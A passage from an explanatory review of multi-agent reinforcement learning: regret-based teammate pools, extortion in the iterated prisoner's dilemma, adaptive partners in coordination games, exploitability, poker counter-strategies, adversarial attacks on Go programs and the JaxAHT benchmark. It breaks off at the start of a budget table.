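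They also trained a new agent from scratch on the finished buffer, using the plain uniform-pool objective. It did about as well as ROTATE's own agent in three games and worse in Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. ROTATE's pool is therefore useful for training agents other than the one it was built for, though meeting the teammates in the order they were added seems to help in some games. This comparison, like those with the other variants, used only three training runs.

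#### Imitators of people

Wang and colleagues also paired the agents with networks that imitate people's recorded Overcooked games. ROTATE's agent scored 61% to 87% of what two copies of the imitator score together. It ranked first in only two of the five kitchens, but it never scored as low as some of its competitors. CoMeDi scored 43% in Asymmetric Advantages, and Minimax Return scored 25% in Forced Coordination. No people took part, so these scores don't show how well ROTATE's agent would work with them.

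#### Errors in the regret estimate

ROTATE can only target the agent's weaknesses if its regret estimates are roughly right, and they may not always be. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round. True regret is never negative, so the supposed best responses must have been worse partners than the ego agent. Wang and colleagues partly blame too little training in each round.

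As a check, they trained new best responses for five of the Counter Circuit teammates, using twice as much training. The new ones scored 0.9 points higher on average, but individual differences ranged from 29.1 points lower to 23.4 points higher. The highest regret in each Counter Circuit round was about 25 to 50 points, so errors of this size could easily change which teammate looks most challenging. Both the old and new scores may also be too low, since *JaxAHT* finds that reinforcement learning from scratch tends to underestimate what a best response can earn.

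### Choosing the environment as well

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) also uses regret to choose environments, in two-player competitive games. Its co-players are frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training, so, unlike ROTATE, it doesn't train co-players to expose the agent's weaknesses. It looks for those weaknesses by trying the existing co-players in random environments and keeping a list, for each co-player, of the environments with the highest regret. It picks co-players uniformly at random for a fixed fraction of draws, and for the rest it picks the co-player whose list contains the highest-regret environment.

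Samvelyan and colleagues tested the agents on 13 laser-tag levels and 21 racing tracks that the agents had not trained on. MAESTRO's agents did best overall against agents trained by six combinations of older methods. On average, they also beat specialists that had trained only on the test levels and tracks.

Samvelyan and colleagues left cooperative games to future work. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to Overcooked, using 6,000 generated kitchens and choosing by lowest return instead of highest regret. In tests with a model of a human player, choosing by return gave better results than choosing by regret in all five new kitchens.

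You and colleagues argue that regret does not measure coordination. This is unconvincing, because regret in a cooperative game measures how much more the team could have earned. A likelier explanation is that return can be observed directly, while regret has to be estimated. They also checked that the cooks could reach everything they needed in every generated kitchen. This removed many of the unsolvable kitchens on which a method that selects for low returns would otherwise waste training.

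## When the co-players adapt too: extortion in the prisoner's dilemma and partners who know several conventions

Every teammate in ROTATE's pool follows a frozen policy, unlike people and programs that learn as they play. A frozen policy can still react to the agent. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the agent's last move, but it follows the same rule in round 100 as in round 1. An adaptive co-player infers how the agent plays from the episode so far and adjusts its own play accordingly. A network with memory can do this even when its weights are frozen.

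Two studies from 2026 test how well training against a pool of non-adaptive policies prepares an agent for adaptive co-players. The agent became easy to exploit in a game of mixed interests and too willing to follow its partners in cooperative games.

### A pool of random tables

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

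Each fixed co-player is a table of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, has probability 1 in the first round and after the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated, and 0 after the other two. The researchers draw all five probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, so the pool is continuous and the agent practically never meets the same table twice.

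Only some of these tables reward cooperation more than defection. If a co-player cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and q after the agent defects, then, leaving aside the first round, constant cooperation earns the agent 2p − 1 points per round and constant defection earns 2q. Cooperating is therefore better only if p exceeds q by more than a half, which happens one time in eight when p and q are uniform random numbers. Most tables in the pool also depend on the co-player's own last move, which complicates the calculation.

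As the theory of the uniform-pool objective predicts, a small recurrent network trained only on this pool inferred from the early rounds what kind of co-player it faced and moved to a best response within the episode.

### How to extort an agent that adapts

Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, a kind of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile for the other player and keeps most of the gain.

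Suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 3/4 after its co-player has cooperated, and always defects after a defection. A co-player who always cooperates earns 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 points per round, while the extorter earns 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If the co-player always defects, both earn nothing. The co-player's best response is therefore to cooperate and earn 40% as much as the extorter.

To the first agent, this extorter looks like another table from the pool, with p = 3/4 and q = 0. Cooperating is the best response to that table, so the agent's regret is zero, and neither the plain average nor minimax regret rewards it for resisting. Refusing to cooperate would make sense only if the extorter might then offer better terms, and the tables in the pool never change.

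The researchers ran the experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning and with predictive policy improvement, which trains the network to predict how games unfold and favours the actions with the best predicted returns. The extorter earned about 1.25 points per round with ordinary reinforcement learning and about 0.9 with the predictive method. Only the first score beats the 1 point available from mutual cooperation, although the predictive extorter still took the larger share. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen predictive agent may have been harder to exploit, or that ordinary reinforcement learning may have found a better exploiter. The more successful exploiter behaved irregularly, and they think it had learned something more complicated than plain extortion.

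People can be extorted too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs with fixed strategies. More than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the participants knew they were playing a computer, perhaps because people see less point in punishing a program than a person.

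### From extortion to cooperation

When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. Two extorters with fixed rules do badly together. If both follow the rule above and open by cooperating, they soon stop cooperating, and each earns about 4 points in the whole episode. If one of them starts returning every act of cooperation, it earns about 6 points and the other earns about 9. If both do so, they cooperate throughout and earn 100 points each.

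More generally, let one player cooperate with probability p after the other has cooperated, let the other do so with probability p′, and let neither cooperate after a defection. If both open by cooperating, the first player's total over a long episode is

$$\frac{1+2p'-p}{1-p\,p'}$$

as long as p and p′ are not both 1. Raising p increases this total whenever p′ is above a half. A p′ above a half is also what makes it worthwhile to cooperate with an extorter in the first place. Each extorter thus gives the other a selfish reason to become more generous, until both play tit-for-tat. If the probabilities start below a half, the incentive runs the other way and both players drift towards defection. The networks in the experiment were free to play far more complicated strategies than these, so the calculation shows only how such a change is possible.

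With ordinary reinforcement learning, the pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back to mutual defection, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

The idea that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). That paper used "naive" learners, which updated their weights between episodes, and "learning-aware" agents, which saw many episodes in a row and learned to steer the naive learners' updates. Weis and colleagues drop this division. Their agents adapt within an episode, which makes them open to extortion, and change their weights across episodes, which lets them learn to extort.

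### Mixing learners into the pool

In the main experiment, the steps happened together. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a random table, without being told which kind it faced. With both learning methods, the agents ended up cooperating with each other. Partway through training, they still opened each episode by trying to extort each other, then cooperated more as the episode went on. Against tables that did not behave like tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

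The researchers repeated the experiment with one change at a time:

| Training | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Half learners, half random tables | Cooperation |
| Learners only | Mutual defection |
| Half and half, with the co-player identified at the start | Mutual defection |

The agents in the last row met exactly the same variety of co-players as those in the first row, so variety alone was not enough. An agent that knows from the start that it faces a learner can treat those games as a separate problem, much like an agent that trains only with learners. Without the label, it has to begin every episode ready to adapt to a tabular co-player, and another learner can use this readiness to extort it.

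The second row is a slightly less controlled comparison for the predictive method, because the researchers also removed the tables from the games used to first train the network to predict. But the agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had no such prediction training, and they also ended up defecting.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion without networks that adapt within an episode. In this study, selfish learners adjust simple strategies to do better against an entire population at once. Pairs of these learners end up in mutual defection, but a population can escape it, in this case because its members learn at different speeds. The study leaves open what would happen if learners met only a sample of opponents, as they do in pool training.

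#### How much one small game can establish

The experiment by Weis and colleagues shows that training on a pool of fixed policies can produce an exploitable agent, for a reason that does not depend much on the details of the game. When an agent learns to respond optimally to a fixed rule, a co-player can gain by committing to a rule whose best response benefits the co-player. The size of the gain varies, and extortion has no purpose in a game where players share all rewards.

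The return to cooperation depends on much more specific conditions. Each player must be able to reward and punish the other in every round, and the learning agents must happen to discover extortion before they settle into defection. The main experiment's results cover only one mixture, half tables and half learners, so they don't show how many learners the pool needs.

The length of the game is another complication. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that if both players know how many rounds there will be, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Games in the experiment always had 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues say this was long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable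 agent might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

The researchers also don't report training a new agent against the agents that the mixed pool produced. Those agents cooperate with one another, but they still adapt to random tables, so an extorter might be able to exploit them. The researchers suggest that the same process could make large pretrained models cooperate, since such models also learn from what happens within a conversation or task. This is a conjecture, since their own network had a memory of only 128 numbers and chose between two moves.

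### Why an agent follows a poor convention

An agent trained on fixed partners has a different problem in a cooperative game. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a cook who joins a kitchen where the staff divide the work badly. The cook could fit in, or could try a better arrangement and see whether the others go along. An agent whose training partners each follow one convention learns only to fit in, because trying anything else with them never works.

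Suppose an agent and its partner earn 1 point per round when both play Left and 3 points per round when both play Right. The partner has just played Left, and ten rounds remain. A fixed partner will play Left to the end, but an adaptive one will switch to Right for good once it sees the agent play Right.

| Agent's plan | With a fixed partner | With an adaptive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Play Left throughout | 10 | 10 |
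| Play Right twice, then match the partner | 8 | 27 |

Trying Right loses the agent 2 points with the fixed partner and gains it 17 with the adaptive one, so it raises the average score once more than about a tenth of partners are adaptive. If the pool has no adaptive partners, the uniform-pool objective trains the agent not to try Right.

#### Three levels of partners

*ConventionPlay* puts adaptive partners into the pool in three stages.

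1. Train 30 or 40 policies by self-play from different random seeds, and sort them into conventions.
2. Train a set of adaptive partners. For each, choose at random a "capability set" of at least two conventions but not all of them, and train a best response to an equal number of policies from each convention in the set. Freeze the results.
3. Train the ego agent against uniform draws from the fixed and adaptive partners together.

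The last stage uses the uniform-pool objective again with a frozen pool, and changes only the kind of partner in it. Limiting what the adaptive partners know is essential, because otherwise the agent could learn to insist on the most valuable convention whenever its partner showed any flexibility. With limited partners, the agent has to find out which conventions they can follow and choose the best of those.

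#### Sorting policies and evening out the weights

Sriraman and colleagues group the policies using a table of their cross-play scores. Policies that score well and badly with the same partners go into the same group. This avoids having to decide how similar two policies' actions are, which was the difficulty with near-copies earlier. It instead compares policies by whom they can work with, which is closer to what matters for the ego agent.

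The groups also make possible the rebalanced sampling described in the first section, which weights conventions equally instead of policies. If there are q conventions and n policies follow convention C, each of these policies gets the probability

$$\frac{1}{q\,n}$$

In a pool of 20 where 17 policies share one convention and the other three each follow their own, uniform sampling gives the common convention 85% of the games. Rebalanced sampling gives each convention 25%, so each of the three lone policies plays five times as often as before.

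The test of rebalancing mentioned in the first section used four conventions that all gave the same reward. Two of them had one action each, one had two and one had six, so self-play found the largest far more often than the others. The researchers had to tell the sorting method how many conventions to look for. The method did better than uniform sampling with every number they tried, and it did best with the correct number.

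Rebalancing can't add variety within a convention. If only one policy represents a convention, the agent may learn that policy's quirks along with the convention, and playing with that policy five times as often could make this worse. The test could show little of this because its partners just repeated one action.

### Results with adaptive partners

Sriraman and colleagues used three games. In the matching game, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds, and each sees the other's last three choices. In the rendezvous game, the players must meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, a simulated workshop, they pass an object back and forth and apply tools to it, and can finish it in five ways. Each game has a version in which all conventions yield the same reward, one in which some yield more than others, and one in which each yields a different reward.

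The test partners were fixed partners, adaptive partners trained on limited sets of conventions, and hand-written adaptive partners. A typical hand-written partner repeats a default action until the agent chooses the one other action in the partner's repertoire. The competing methods were FCP, MEP, LIPO, two versions of CoMeDi and two versions of SyKLRBR. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, each a best response to all the levels below.

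The table covers the versions in which every convention has a different reward. It gives the return as a percentage of the best possible with each partner, averaged over partners and five training runs. "Best rival" is the competing method that scored highest in that case.

| Game | Fixed: best rival | Fixed: *ConventionPlay* | Trained adaptive: best rival | Trained adaptive: *ConventionPlay* | Hand-written adaptive: best rival | Hand-written adaptive: *ConventionPlay* |
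|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 95 | 86 | 64 | 81 | 49 | 51 |
| Rendezvous | 88 | 97 | 75 | 91 | 63 | 78 |
| Task-Relay | 61 | 63 | 18 | 67 | 29 | 68 |

*ConventionPlay* did better with adaptive partners in every game, though only slightly with the hand-written ones in the matching game. The hand-written partners are the fairest test, because the trained ones were produced in much the same way as the partners in *ConventionPlay*'s own pool. These results use the better of two methods for sorting policies into conventions. With the other method, *ConventionPlay* scored 42% with the hand-written partners in the matching game, below the best rival.

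The gap was widest in Task-Relay, where two agents that both prefer to follow can each wait indefinitely for the other to commit. SyKLRBR scored only 4% or less there with the trained adaptive partners, even though its final agent had also trained with adaptive partners. The partners it trained with had learned from the full range of conventions, so the limits in *ConventionPlay*'s pool may explain the difference. The number of adaptive partners may also matter, since adding more of them to *ConventionPlay*'s pool helped up to a moderate number and then made little difference.

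#### What probing costs

When the partner in the matching game was fixed on the least valuable convention, most other agents adopted that convention after one to three rounds, while *ConventionPlay*'s agent kept trying alternatives for three to six of the 20 rounds. The extra attempts don't help with a fixed partner, but the agent doesn't know at first whether its partner can adapt.

Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5%. In the matching game, the loss in points is indeed under 1% of the maximum. But as a share of the score possible with each partner, it is 9 percentage points, presumably because the agent wastes the most rounds on partners whose convention yields few points anyway. The loss in points was also larger in one version of Task-Relay, where *ConventionPlay* scored 74 with fixed partners and SyKLRBR scored 81.

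Steering partners towards a convention helps less when all conventions give the same reward, since none is better than the others. In that version of Task-Relay, FCP beat *ConventionPlay* by 90 to 83 with fixed partners and by 77 to 71 with hand-written adaptive ones. But in the matching game with equal rewards, *ConventionPlay* scored 86 with trained adaptive partners, while the next-best method scored 72. This is probably because two followers can keep switching to each other's last action and never match, so it helps if one leads.

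Two leaders might have the opposite problem. An earlier version of the method, from April 2026, chose its limited partners differently and also paired each finished agent with a copy of itself. In a matching game with unequal payoffs, these pairs reached 60% of the best possible return, the lowest of four methods, while SyKLRBR's pairs reached 92%. In the rendezvous game, the earlier version's pairs did slightly better than those of the other methods.

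### The same agents with and without adaptive partners

*ConventionPlay* differs from competing methods in several ways at once. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by training the same six network designs on fixed partners and then on adaptive ones. The game is a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each needing an ingredient from both cooks. The cooks cannot talk, but they play five episodes in a row, so they can settle on a recipe as they go.

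The adaptive partners were again frozen networks that had learned to work with fixed partners, and the ego agent trained with one drawn uniformly. When tested with new adaptive partners, agents trained on fixed partners succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes, depending on the design. The same designs succeeded in 68% to 92% after training with adaptive partners. LIAM, which learns to reconstruct what its co-player sees and does, rose from 50% to 70%, so modelling the partner better evidently did not make up for training without adaptive partners. However, the test partners differed from the adaptive training partners only in their random seeds, so the comparison favours training with adaptive partners.

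The adaptive partners had learned to wait, committing to a recipe second in about 86% of episodes with a fixed partner. The new ego agent learned to commit first. It did so in 80% of episodes with adaptive partners, compared with 23% to 46% for the agents trained on fixed partners.

In a study with 25 people, *NestRL*'s agent delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, against 52.0% for PACE, the strongest of the methods trained on fixed partners (p = 0.024). Its success rate rose over the five episodes, and PACE's did not. The two agents also differed in network design, and the study did not include a version of PACE trained with adaptive partners, so network design rather than the pool may explain part of the difference.

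Biswas and colleagues freeze each level before training the next because two agents that learn together can invent private signals, like the handshakes described earlier, while a frozen partner cannot learn a new one. They prove that no such signals arise if the first level has none, assuming that one policy is a best response to every partner in the pool. This assumption fails whenever an agent has to spend time finding out who its partner is, as in the ten-round matching game, where even the best agent loses half a point.

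### Partners that no training covers

Adding adaptive partners to the pool raises the question of which ones to add. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with all of them, even if every partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. (Loftin later worked on *ConventionPlay*.)

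Their simplest example has two possible partners. One cooperates as long as the agent plays its first action, and the other as long as the agent plays its second. Cooperation pays 2 points per round. After one wrong move, either partner switches permanently to a safe action that pays 1 point per round whatever the agent does. The agent has to choose before it knows which partner it has, so it can do no better than toss a coin, which gives it an average of 1.5 points per round with each partner.

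The problem remains even when partners are forgiving. A partner who uses fictitious play responds to all of the agent's past actions, so if the agent has played one action for 1,000 rounds, it must play the other for about as long before the partner follows. An agent that gives up sooner will wrongly conclude that the partner can't change. The general proof uses partners who would always change eventually, but take longer to do so as the game goes on.

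*ConventionPlay*'s partners are much easier to deal with because a few rounds of probing do no lasting harm. With the unforgiving partners in the example, one wrong probe would halve the return for the rest of the game. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such partners may seem unrealistic in a cooperative setting, but point out that an agent might reasonably retreat to a safe option when its partner does something unexpected. An agent trained only with partners that tolerate probing would have no reason to probe carefully.

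## Opponents trained to beat the finished agent

Once training ends, the ego agent's policy is fixed, and someone can train an opponent against it just as the agent trained against its pool. A high average reward over the pool doesn't guarantee a good result against such an opponent.

Exploitability measures how much a policy can lose in this way. In a two-player zero-sum game, let v be the value of the game, which is the average return that an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player. The exploitability of a policy π is

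$$\text{ex}(\pi)=v-\min_{\rho}J(\pi,\rho)$$

where ρ can be any opponent at all, not just a member of the pool. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Suppose the pool for a one-round game of rock-paper-scissors has ten members. Four always play Rock, three always play Paper and three always play Scissors. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, so the value of the game is zero. Against this pool, Paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points, Rock averages 0 and Scissors averages −0.1. Always playing Paper therefore maximizes the uniform-pool objective. But an opponent who always plays Scissors then wins every game, so the exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Playing each move with equal probability would average 0 points against any opponent, including this pool.

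An agent that remembers earlier rounds can earn the highest possible score against the pool and still be exploitable. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with the same opponent, opening with Paper and then always playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. It averages 9.1 points against the pool, the most any agent can earn, but an opponent who knows the rule wins all ten rounds, so the agent's exploitability is 10. Another agent might follow the same rule but switch to random moves as soon as the opponent changes its move. It also averages 9.1, because nobody in the pool ever changes moves, but its exploitability is only 2, because an attacker can beat it only in the first two rounds and breaks even after that.

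### Trading gains for safety in poker

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) studied two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded millions of hands played by each of seven programs, built a simplified model of each program, and computed a best response to each model. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

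Each best response beat the program it was built to beat, but most did badly against the others. The response to PsOpti4, a strong program, won 137 millibets per hand from it but lost to all six of the others, including a later version of PsOpti4. Even A60, a very weak program, beat the best responses to the other six programs, although it lost 2,170 millibets per hand to the best response to it and 93 to an approximate equilibrium strategy.

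Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. The agent prepares for an opponent who follows the model σ with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\,p\,J(\pi,\sigma)+(1-p)\,\min_{\rho}J(\pi,\rho)\Big]$$

At p = 1 this gives a best response to the model, and at p = 0 it gives an equilibrium strategy. If σ is a uniform draw from a pool, the first term is the uniform-pool objective, and the second penalizes the agent for being exploitable. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) writes the same problem as a game that starts with a random event only the opponent sees. Any method for finding equilibria can then solve it.

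The solution has a useful property: no policy that is equally or less exploitable can earn more against the model, because such a policy would score higher on the objective. The objective also limits the risk. Let g be the amount by which the agent's return against the model exceeds v. An equilibrium strategy earns at least v in both terms, so the solution must do at least as well overall, which means

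$$\text{ex}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,g$$

At p = 0.5, the agent risks at most as much as it gains. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version in Leduc poker and found that at this setting the exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, though it could exceed the gain when the opponent was already close to optimal.

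In the rock-paper-scissors example, setting p to 0.9 gives a policy that plays Paper two thirds of the time and Rock one third. Rock breaks even against this pool and beats Scissors, which beats Paper. The policy keeps two thirds of the best response's gain but has only a third of its exploitability. Playing the best response two thirds of the time and the equal mixture otherwise would score the same against the pool but be twice as exploitable. If p is below 5/6, the solution is the equal mixture, because the opponent's free choices can cancel out the pool's bias towards Rock.

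For the poker programs, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets per hand. The table shows winnings against four of the programs.

| Opponent | Approximate equilibrium | Restricted Nash response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |

Against S1399, the restricted response kept 88% of what a best response gains over the equilibrium strategy. It kept about half against PsOpti4 and about a quarter against the two weak programs. Restricted responses also did better than best responses against programs they were not designed for. Across all the opponents, the restricted response to PsOpti4 won 43 millibets per hand on average, while the best response to PsOpti4 lost 129.

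The researchers also built two adaptive players that chose among four responses during a match according to how well each response was doing. Against two programs from other developers, the player using restricted responses won more than the equilibrium strategy did, while the one using best responses did poorly. This is good evidence that limiting exploitability helps against unfamiliar opponents, not only hostile ones.

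The figure of 100 millibets applies to a simplified version of poker that treats many different hands as the same, but a strategy may be much easier to exploit in the full game. *DeepStack* (2017), which introduced a program for poker without fixed bet sizes, found that competition programs built on such simplifications were at least four times as exploitable as folding every hand.

An agent that keeps learning during play faces the same trade-off, because the more closely it fits one opponent, the easier it is for others to exploit. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, fit a model to the current opponent but keep the model close to a set of five opponents from earlier training. They tested this on simulated robots, each controlled jointly by two players, one trying to move the robot forward and the other backward. They report that the agent adapted to a new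 opponent and remained hard to exploit, even for a second opponent that kept training against it.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that uses its earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider range of past versions, and a set of weak hand-written players. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve new ones. Hiding the earlier hands from it roughly halved both figures.

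To check that the agent had not become weak, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium strategy, and it nearly broke even. This shows very little about exploitability, since a player who always chooses Rock also breaks even against the equilibrium mixture in rock-paper-scissors. A better test would be an opponent trained against the agent, particularly one that can pretend to be weak for a while, since adaptive agents were open to extortion in the prisoner's dilemma.

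### Populations of adversaries

Researchers can't calculate exploitability exactly in larger games, so they freeze the agent, train an attacker against it, and measure how well the attacker does. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker may exist.

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers to beat the finished simulated robots from Bansal and colleagues' study. The attackers needed only 3% as many training steps as the robots had. In a game where one player has to stop the other from getting past, some attackers succeeded by falling over and curling into a ball. Retraining a robot against its attacker protected it from that attacker but made it worse against ordinary opponents, and a newly trained attacker could still beat it.

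Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that the retraining had used too little variety. They tested a larger population of adversaries in two simple zero-sum games. One was laser tag, modified so that a player loses a point when hit. The other, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the target. The aggressor tries to get close to the target and keep the defender away from it. The players can also send each other any of 50 messages that have no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore these messages, but the researchers could not train a successful adversary without them.

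Their defence trains one ego agent and n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between the opponents learning to beat a fixed ego agent and the ego agent learning against all n fixed opponents. Every agent trains for 25 million steps.

To measure robustness, Czempin and Gleave froze the ego agent and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the agent itself had trained. They recorded how many steps an attacker needed to beat the agent. In Simple Push, where the two roles are unequal, this meant doing better than the agent's own training opponents. They trained five agents for each setting and three attackers against each agent.

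In laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to overtake agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to overtake agents trained with a population of 80. The number of steps generally rose with population size, but the results were noisy and the relative gains were smaller for the larger populations. *DiffFP* (2025) also mentions diminishing returns from larger populations.

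However, population training in laser tag only delayed a successful attack, because attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average return fell after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents were harder to beat by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against a self-play agent may be less stable. The self-play agents also varied widely, and some were robust without any defence.

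The results were better in Simple Push, where the researchers defended the aggressor, the more vulnerable role. Attackers needed at least 25 million steps to get ahead of the population-trained agents, and even after 50 million their lead was small. Training against two opponents worked as well as training against sixteen, perhaps because the game allows only a few broad strategies.

The defence takes n + 1 times as much training as self-play. With 80 opponents, it takes about 2 billion steps and raises the training an attacker needs from under 15 million steps to under 30 million. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training can still be worthwhile, since a defender may be able to limit how often outsiders play against the agent. The experiment did not include self-play agents given the same total training, but the researchers expect that extra self-play would usually add nothing once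 an agent has stopped improving.

The opponents in this population are fixed while the ego agent learns, so the agent's objective is close to the uniform-pool objective. Between these phases, every opponent learns to exploit the agent's latest policy, so the population keeps finding new weaknesses, as ROTATE's new teammates do. A pool frozen before training can't do this, and would probably make the agent less robust. But the opponents replace their old strategies as they learn, so the agent may forget how to beat the old ones.

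### Superhuman Go programs

Even an agent far stronger than any human can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed this with KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main method, the "cyclic" attack, exploits KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones.

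Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in place: KataGo's developer had added practice games that start from hand-written examples of the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original network design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat the defended programs. More search steps per move make a program stronger, and KataGo is superhuman with about 64 or more.

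| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 search steps per move. The attackers also had the advantage of querying the defender's network while choosing their own moves.

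By the end of the nine rounds, however, the defender beat every earlier attacker, apparently because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds, which in effect gave it a pool of past attackers to train against. But it failed to generalise even within a single family of attacks. The new attackers mostly won with variations of the same cyclic attack, which a human would find no harder to handle than the original.

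Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against copies of itself. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They therefore suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods such as PSRO that might find the weaknesses on their own. They tested neither idea, so it is unclear whether a large enough pool would work in Go.

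In theory, repeated rounds of attack and defence may not be enough. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *PATROL* that such training need not converge even in simple zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where it can cycle. Their method instead searches directly for an equilibrium, which would guarantee a minimum return against every attacker. They prove that the method converges in the limit, and report that its agents resisted attacks better than agents trained by self-play or fictitious play in games including simulated robotics and StarCraft II. However, the guarantee depends on reaching the equilibrium, which a finite training run may not do.

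### Newer tests of robustness

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a two-player game. Almost all the agents trained with PSRO or an AlphaStar-style league were harder to exploit than the single-player agent they started from. But a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them, so none was close to an equilibrium.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of the agent's available moves instead of playing against it. Choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a version of Leduc poker with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. This is another case in which agents trained by self-play depended heavily on conditions that always held during training, though it doesn't measure exploitability,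 because the attacker changes the rules of the game.

The work on ROTATE showed that the most damaging partner in a cooperative game is often just a saboteur. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports that attackers prevented from sabotaging themselves still found real weaknesses in agents that had finished training.

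## The methods compared under equal compute: the JaxAHT benchmark of 2026

Most comparisons of cooperative methods so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods. Training time, pool size and test partners differ from paper to paper, so a method that leads in one may not lead in another. *JaxAHT* compares ten methods on the same five tasks, with equal training budgets and separate tuning for each method.

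Such a study needs thousands of training runs. The library makes them practical by running the games and the learning together on a graphics processor. Training 300 copies of LIAM took 126 minutes, while running the older code 300 times in a row would take an estimated 202 hours. For a single copy, the library is only about five times faster.

### The design

Two of the tasks are foraging games played on 7-by-7 and 12-by-12 grids. Two are Overcooked kitchens, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. The fifth is Mini Hanabi, a version of the card game with three colours and three ranks instead of five of each.

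The researchers left out the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination kitchens because an earlier benchmark, *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found that they hardly separate the methods. Even self-play did well in both. But in the ROTATE experiments, run by a different group, scores in these kitchens varied a great deal between methods, so the comparison may have lost some information by leaving them out.

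For each method and task, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, except for Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), where they tried all 90 possible combinations, for a total of about 6,750. For each method and task, they kept the combination with the highest average return with a group of validation teammates. They then trained with it from five random seeds and tested the results with a third group of teammates not used in training or tuning. Choosing settings by test score would have selected some that scored well by luck.

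In Cramped Room, the same method could score well or badly depending on its settings, so a comparison between a carefully tuned method and a barely tuned one could easily rank them in the wrong order.

The table gives the final training budgets in time steps.

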